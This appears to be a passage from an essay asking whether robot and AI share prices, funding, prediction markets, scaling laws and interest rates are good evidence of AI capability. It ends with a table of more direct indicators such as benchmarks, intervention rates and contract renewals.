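UBTech, another Chinese maker of humanoids, listed earlier, in Hong Kong in December 2023, at HK$90 a share. The shares reached HK$328 in March 2024, when the company was worth more than HK$130 billion. They were at about HK$55 by the end of 2024 and later fell to HK$40.80, nearly 88% below the peak.

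At the peak, UBTech had sold hardly any humanoids. Huang (2024) reports in *"The first humanoid robot stock" is being squeezed for excess water* that it sold only ten of its Walker robots from 2021 to mid-2023, for 59.8 million yuan in total. The company mostly sold other products, such as teaching robots, and it lost 1.27 billion yuan in 2023.

UBTech's humanoid sales rose sharply after its shares had collapsed. The company sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 for 820 million yuan, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). The reported growth rate of 35,866% implies that it sold three the year before. *China's UBtech Robotics rallies, dodges broader AI rout on strong humanoid orders* (2026) reports that the shares reached HK$121.30 in June 2026 after strong advance orders for a home robot. That was about three times their low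 but 63% below their peak.

Investors who bought in March 2024 were therefore right that UBTech would sell many more humanoids, but most of them would still have been losing money two years later. The share price peaked well before sales rose, so it was arguably an early signal of them. But the shares were near their lowest just before sales rose from three robots to more than a thousand, so anyone using the price to predict when sales would rise would have got the timing wrong.

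The sharpest fall in UBTech's shares, nearly 32% on December 30, 2024, had little to do with its robots. Hong Kong rules had stopped the original shareholders from selling for the first year, and this lock-up had just ended. Qiao (2025), in *Chinese Robot Firm Ubtech Rebounds*, adds that the chairman had also ended an agreement with other shareholders to act together, so each could decide separately whether to sell. The shares rose 10.6% on January 6, after several of these shareholders promised to keep their shares for another year.

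Everyone knew when the lock-up would end, and share prices also fall at such times in unrelated industries. When the robot maker Dobot's own lock-up ended, its shares fell by as much as 16.3%, according to The Standard's *Lock up expiries drag down shares of listed Hong Kong companies*. Shares in TransThera, a drug developer, fell about 17% after a similar restriction ended. A sale by people who know a company well could still be bad news about its products.

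### Markets compared with analysts

In late 2025, analysts and investors disagreed about humanoids. The Star's *China's robotics stocks face investor scrutiny* (2025) reports that Chinese robotics shares traded at about 58 times the next year's expected earnings, compared with 32 times for a broader index of Chinese technology companies. Morgan Stanley thought investors were too excited and forecast sales of 12,000 humanoids in 2026, while optimists expected more than 100,000.

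Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, already more than three times Morgan Stanley's forecast. If the total for 2026 is near 60,000, as Smart Analytics Global expected in August, Morgan Stanley's forecast will be about five times too low, and the optimists' figure of 100,000 will be closer, at about 1.7 times too high.

Morgan Stanley's reasoning has proved sounder than its numerical forecast. The bank doubted that robots were efficient enough for industrial work. Buyers of robotics shares were right to expect growth, but most of it came from other uses. HSBC also warned in July 2026 that shipments were unlikely to keep growing for more than a year or two unless the robots' AI improved significantly. Shipments rose again in the third quarter, and it is too early to tell whether HSBC was right.

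Investment banks and traders also disagreed about Unitree's value. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) reports that, before the listing, Chinese banks widely estimated that the company's value could exceed 40 billion yuan. Even at its lowest, the company's market value was four times that amount. Nobody can yet say which valuation was more accurate, because that depends on many years of future profits, so the higher market price does not show that the banks were wrong.

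### Prediction markets

A prediction market lets people bet on a specific event, so the bets can be directly about capability. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If the contract costs 30 cents, traders probably think the chance is about 30%. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus instead collect probabilities from their members and score them once the outcome is known.

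Prediction markets are less useful for distant dates. If everyone agrees that an event has a 50% chance of happening within ten years, but the contract pays only at the end, traders who could earn 5% a year elsewhere would pay about 31 cents for it. Reading that price as a probability would be badly misleading. For a one-year contract on an equally likely event, they would pay nearly 48 cents. A market could therefore be quite informative about whether Tesla will deliver an Optimus to an outside customer by the end of 2027, but much less so about Morgan Stanley's forecast of a billion humanoids in 2050. Markets that pay interest on traders' money reduce this problem.

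The outcome of a bet also depends heavily on its wording. In 2022 the programmer John Carmack bet fellow programmer Jeff Atwood $10,000 that Level 5 cars, which can drive themselves anywhere a person could, would be available to passengers in major cities by the start of 2030. Waymo's cars are only Level 4, so Atwood could win even if Waymo were carrying passengers in every large American city. When Tesla's taxi service started in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the front passenger seat to monitor each ride, so a prediction-market contract on whether Tesla would "launch robotaxis" could have paid out either way, depending on its rules.

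A fair comparison with analysts or founders would use market prices from a date chosen in advance, such as a year before the deadline. On the last day, a contract on a robot that obviously will not arrive might trade at two cents. That price would earn a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, but by then anyone could have made the same forecast.

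## Whether the robotics record applies to AI software

The robotics record may be a poor guide to AI in general, because money buys different things in each field. Language model developers spend most of their money on computing power, and researchers have measured how performance improves as computing power increases. When GM ordered thousands of robots in the 1980s, nobody could calculate how much each extra million dollars would improve robots' performance at assembly. AI software has not always had this advantage either, since 1980s expert systems improved only as fast as programmers could write rules.

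### Computing power and performance

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to the resources that go into training it. Kaplan and colleagues published a well-known one in 2020. It is a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by about the same percentage. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues separated the effect of a model's size from the effect of the amount of training text:

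> error = lowest possible error + a ÷ (number of parameters)^α + b ÷ (amount of text)^β

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Researchers estimate a, b, α and β from models they have already trained. Before paying to train a much larger model, a developer could use these estimates to predict roughly how well it would guess the next word.

Predicting the next word is not the same as doing something useful, so *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. It covered 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025. Ten times as much training compute (the computing power used to train a model) multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2, so a model that scored 50% would be expected to score about 69%.

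Among the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The top score, adjusted for guessing, rose from 30% for Llama 2 in 2023 to 85% for GPT-4.5 in early 2025, while training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold. The researchers estimated that the extra compute could account for all of the improvement.

Compute is a much weaker guide to any single model's score. Across all 809 models, it explained only 32% of the differences in scores, and one company could train two models whose compute efficiency differed more than 40-fold. The compute figures for large proprietary models are outside estimates, although Mertens and colleagues got similar results without them.

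The link from money to compute is fairly well documented too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year. Each dollar of hardware therefore bought about a third more computing power every year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI.

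A large funding round for an AI software company is probably better evidence of future capability than Figure's was, mainly because the money helps to produce the capability, an effect that has been measured. The round is still poor evidence of what the company's current models can do, and outsiders can usually try those for themselves.

The link between computing capacity and capability has not been steady, though. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, yet progress in capability sped up. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models,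 which work through a problem before answering. The best score among models without this feature had risen by 6 points a year.

The comparison is loose because chip sales include chips used to serve users. Mertens and colleagues also left reasoning models out of their main analysis, so their result may not describe the newest systems. Still, a new method seems to have improved capability more than spending the same money on the old one would have. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, estimated from two families of Llama models that each year developers got four to five times as much out of the same compute as the year before. The margin of error ran from no gain to a tenfold gain. A funding total cannot show how much of this kind of improvement a company will find.

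### Robot data

Researchers have also begun to measure how inputs affect performance in robotics. *Teach and Grow* (2026) describes a broad review of robot-learning studies, which found that performance improves roughly as a power law with data, model size and computing power. Adding data from a variety of places and objects often helps more than adding recordings of the same situation.

Gains from more data can be slow. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), a robot model's average score rose from 0.47 after training on 100,000 demonstrations to 0.58 after a million, where 1 is perfect. Ten times as much data closed about a fifth of the remaining gap. At that rate, reaching 0.9 would take roughly another millionfold increase in data. Such a long extrapolation isn't reliable, but it suggests that demonstrations alone will not be enough.

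Several groups have tried a cheaper source of training data, video from cameras that people wear while they work with their hands. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained models at Nvidia on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of this video. Each doubling of the hours cut the error in predicting hand movements by about the same amount. This pattern fit the results almost perfectly, though there were only five data points. Real robots also did better with each increase in hours. *Motus2* (2026) found the same pattern with 2,000 to 20,000 hours of stereo video, but only for prediction error.

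*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) is a cleaner test of whether the video itself helps, because it kept the robot data, the number of training steps and the later demonstrations the same. The success rate on real robots rose with every increase in video, up to 7,831 hours. The test covered four tasks with 20 attempts at each, so one lucky attempt changes a task's success rate by 5 percentage points.

Computing power has a measured effect as well. *RoboJEPA* (2026) trained models to predict the results of a robot's actions, then fitted a curve to the errors of those with up to 2 billion parameters. The curve predicted the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion parameters quite accurately. The predictions of an ordinary power law had two to three times as much error.

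These results make robot funding a somewhat better signal of capability than before, because investors in humanoids can afford far more recording than these studies used. But no one who funded humanoids in 2022 could have relied on findings from 2025 and 2026.

The evidence also covers a small range. Zheng and colleagues increased their data 20-fold, while the compute behind the best language models in Mertens and colleagues' study grew nearly 5,000-fold. The results come from laboratory tasks. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) notes that a robot model can cope well with new situations while its data on handling objects still limits its precision. *Teach and Grow* notes that existing scaling laws mostly leave out robots that keep learning in use. None of these studies measured how spending affects how many hours a robot can work for a customer without help.

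Robot data is also harder to buy than chips. *Mind to Hand* (2025) attributes the shortage of good robot data to physical constraints and the cost of labelling, and uses a scaling law in which data adds less each time it is repeated. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the cost of real data grows with every episode, while the cost of simulated data comes mostly from computing power and building scenes.

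Simulation could therefore make robotics more like language modelling. *Physical AI* describes a model, trained first on 630,000 simulated movements, that matched an earlier Physical Intelligence model trained largely on real robots. These results are strongest for tasks that depend on shape and position, such as picking things up and putting them down. In a study of pushing objects, simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data was scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the amount of real data grew too.

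### What total AI spending includes

Scaling laws relate performance to the compute used in training, but total AI investment also pays for buildings, electricity and the chips used to serve users. In an invented example, one company spends $40 billion and uses 80% of it to serve users, while another spends $20 billion and uses 30% that way. That leaves the first company $8 billion for research and training, and the second $14 billion. Someone who ranked them by total spending would wrongly expect the first company to have the better next model.

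Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Buying better chips can therefore increase the number of people companies can serve much more than it increases the computing power they have for training.

Investment totals can count the same money twice, once when investors fund an AI laboratory and again when the laboratory's payments help a cloud company build a data centre. Some of the money companies commit now is for data centres that will open in 2028, so it cannot explain how good today's models are.

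Spending on capacity to serve users provides some information. If people are already using the models, the spending reflects deployment, which is better evidence than a promise. If companies only expect people to use them, it resembles GM's early orders for robots, which came before any experience of using them.

### The fall in AI shares in 2026

On November 5, 2026, an index of chip makers' shares fell as much as 11.2% during the day. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that Nvidia lost 9% and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, lost 12%. Nasdaq 100 companies were on course to lose more than $2 trillion of market value in one day.

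Four days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The previous record was 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch's trend, fitted to models released up to June, had projected about 168 for that week, with a 90% interval from about 164 to 174. The score was therefore at the top of the expected range in the same week that investors were selling.

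The sellers had other reasons. Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and investors worried that this would slow data-centre construction. They also worried about financing, construction delays and whether AI spending would pay off. The bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the data-centre capacity the United States was expected to add in 2028. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, also connects the fall to votes against data centres two days earlier. Chip makers' profits depend on how many data centres companies build, and voters can change that number without affecting any AI model.

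A smaller fall in September is even weaker evidence of technical failure. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite lost 147 points, well under 1%, after executives of AI companies called for slower development. They would have little reason to ask for that if the technology had stalled.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI shares fall sharply in 25% of quarters when progress has stalled and in 20% of quarters when it has not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25, so an observer who thought a stall was 10% likely would raise that to only 12% after a sharp fall. The record score should then lower the estimate to well below 10%.

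This single episode cannot show how often falls in share prices do accompany technical failure. It is also a slightly unfair test of the traders, because most of them could not have seen Fable 5.2's score on November 5. It does show that shares can fall very sharply while the models are improving as fast as ever, just as robot use kept growing after 1985 while American robot makers lost money.

The fall could still affect later models. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record, which suggests that borrowing for data centres was becoming more expensive. If companies buy fewer chips as a result, the scaling evidence implies slower progress, and Mertens and colleagues warn that slower growth in compute could significantly slow improvement in the best models. A crash in AI shares may therefore be weak evidence about present capability but somewhat stronger evidence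 about capability in a few years.

### What interest rates might reveal

Share prices depend on which companies end up with the profits. Interest rates may avoid this problem because they reflect expectations about the whole economy. Halperin, Mazlish and Chow (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, used them to ask whether markets expect transformative AI, meaning AI that would either speed up economic growth enormously or threaten human extinction. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, that prices reflect the available information.)

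They argue that either prospect should raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and more reason to borrow and spend now. People who think they may not survive also have less reason to save. Lenders can then demand higher rates. In a simple version of the theory,

> real interest rate = impatience + expected growth in consumption + yearly risk of extinction

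With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 10% instead, the rate would be 11%. A 2% yearly risk of extinction would add 2 percentage points to either rate.

Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when the essay appeared. Halperin and colleagues thought that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. Someone who trusts markets as forecasters would favor the first explanation, but rates alone are not enough to tell which is right.

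It also matters how strongly people would have to believe in transformative AI before interest rates moved. Suppose growth stays at 2% for 15 years, and then an AI boom might raise it to 10% for the next 15. If we ignore extinction, the same theory gives the following real rate on a 30-year loan.

| Chance that people give the boom | 30-year real interest rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.2% |
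| 50% | 4.4% |
| 100% | 7.0% |

The interest rate barely rises at first because people still want savings in case no boom comes. Low rates are therefore fairly good evidence that investors as a whole are not confident of a boom, but they are consistent with investors giving it a one in ten chance. A change of 0.2 points could easily come from something else, such as government borrowing.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on rates depends on the kind of growth. If AI brought treatments that nobody can buy today, for example, people might save more to afford them, and rates could fall. The extinction half of the argument faces a different objection. Someone who borrows heavily because the world may end is in serious trouble if it doesn't, so people may plan mainly for the outcomes in which they survive.

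Other work supports the original conclusion. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) presents the argument as an academic paper. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) proposes another reason for interest rates to rise. In its model, AI takes over people's work, and each household's share of the income from that work depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Even moderate versions of this assumption raise rates substantially before then. If Maresca is right, low rates are stronger evidence that markets do not expect transformative AI soon.

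Even in a perfectly efficient bond market, interest rates would reflect expected growth and survival, and AI capability only indirectly. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Halperin discussed the gap between AI's strong benchmark results and its limited economic effects so far. A model could do most office work well and still leave growth nearly unchanged for years if companies were slow to reorganise, as American factories were with robots. Interest rates could then be correctly low even though AI was very capable.

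### More direct indicators

| Indicator | What it measures | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funding | What investors will pay for a chance of future profit | Investors copy one another, buy long shots and pay for much besides research |
| Held-out benchmarks | How often a model solves test problems kept out of its training | Developers can train on similar problems, and most jobs are less tidy than a test |
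| Paid work completed | How often a client would accept the finished result | The projects may be unusually easy to hand over, and the count may ignore the cost of checking |
| Intervention rate | How often a person has to help or take over | Companies can choose easy conditions, and people may miss mistakes |
| Contract renewals | Whether customers who have used a product pay for it again | Prices may be below cost, switching may be expensive, and the evidence arrives late |

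Benchmarks are the quickest of these to collect, but even a simple score depends on testers' choices. Claude Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model, had safeguards that blocked some requests, and testers could count a blocked question as a failure or pass it to a different Anthropic model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw such a switch on roughly 8% of tasks. If a model would otherwise get 90% right, counting 8% of questions as failures could lower its score to about 83%.

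A high score may also matter little for ordinary use. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) recommends the record-setting model for difficult, complex or long tasks, but thinks it is not noticeably better than Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday tasks.

Tests based on real work come closer to measuring what a customer would pay for. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that people have already been paid to do, and measures whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the human's. Such a test is much harder to pass by recognising familiar questions. But a freelance project usually comes with a written brief and all the necessary files, whereas an employee often has to find out what the task is.

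Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks of that kind from Epoch AI's own research. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. One employer with specialised work is a narrow sample, but the result is a reason to read a record index score as evidence of rapid improvement and to look elsewhere for evidence that a model can do a job unsupervised.

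Intervention rates are probably a less reliable measure of capability for software than for robots. A driverless car that gets stuck blocks the street until someone helps, but an AI agent that misreads a contract may still produce a tidy summary, so nobody notices the error and intervenes. A low rate is good evidence only if someone also checks a random sample of the finished work.

Renewals partly address this problem, because customers discover many mistakes over a year. But a customer who renews a yearly contract is often judging a model that the developer has already replaced. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. Renewals are therefore better evidence about whether AI is useful at all than about what the newest model can do.
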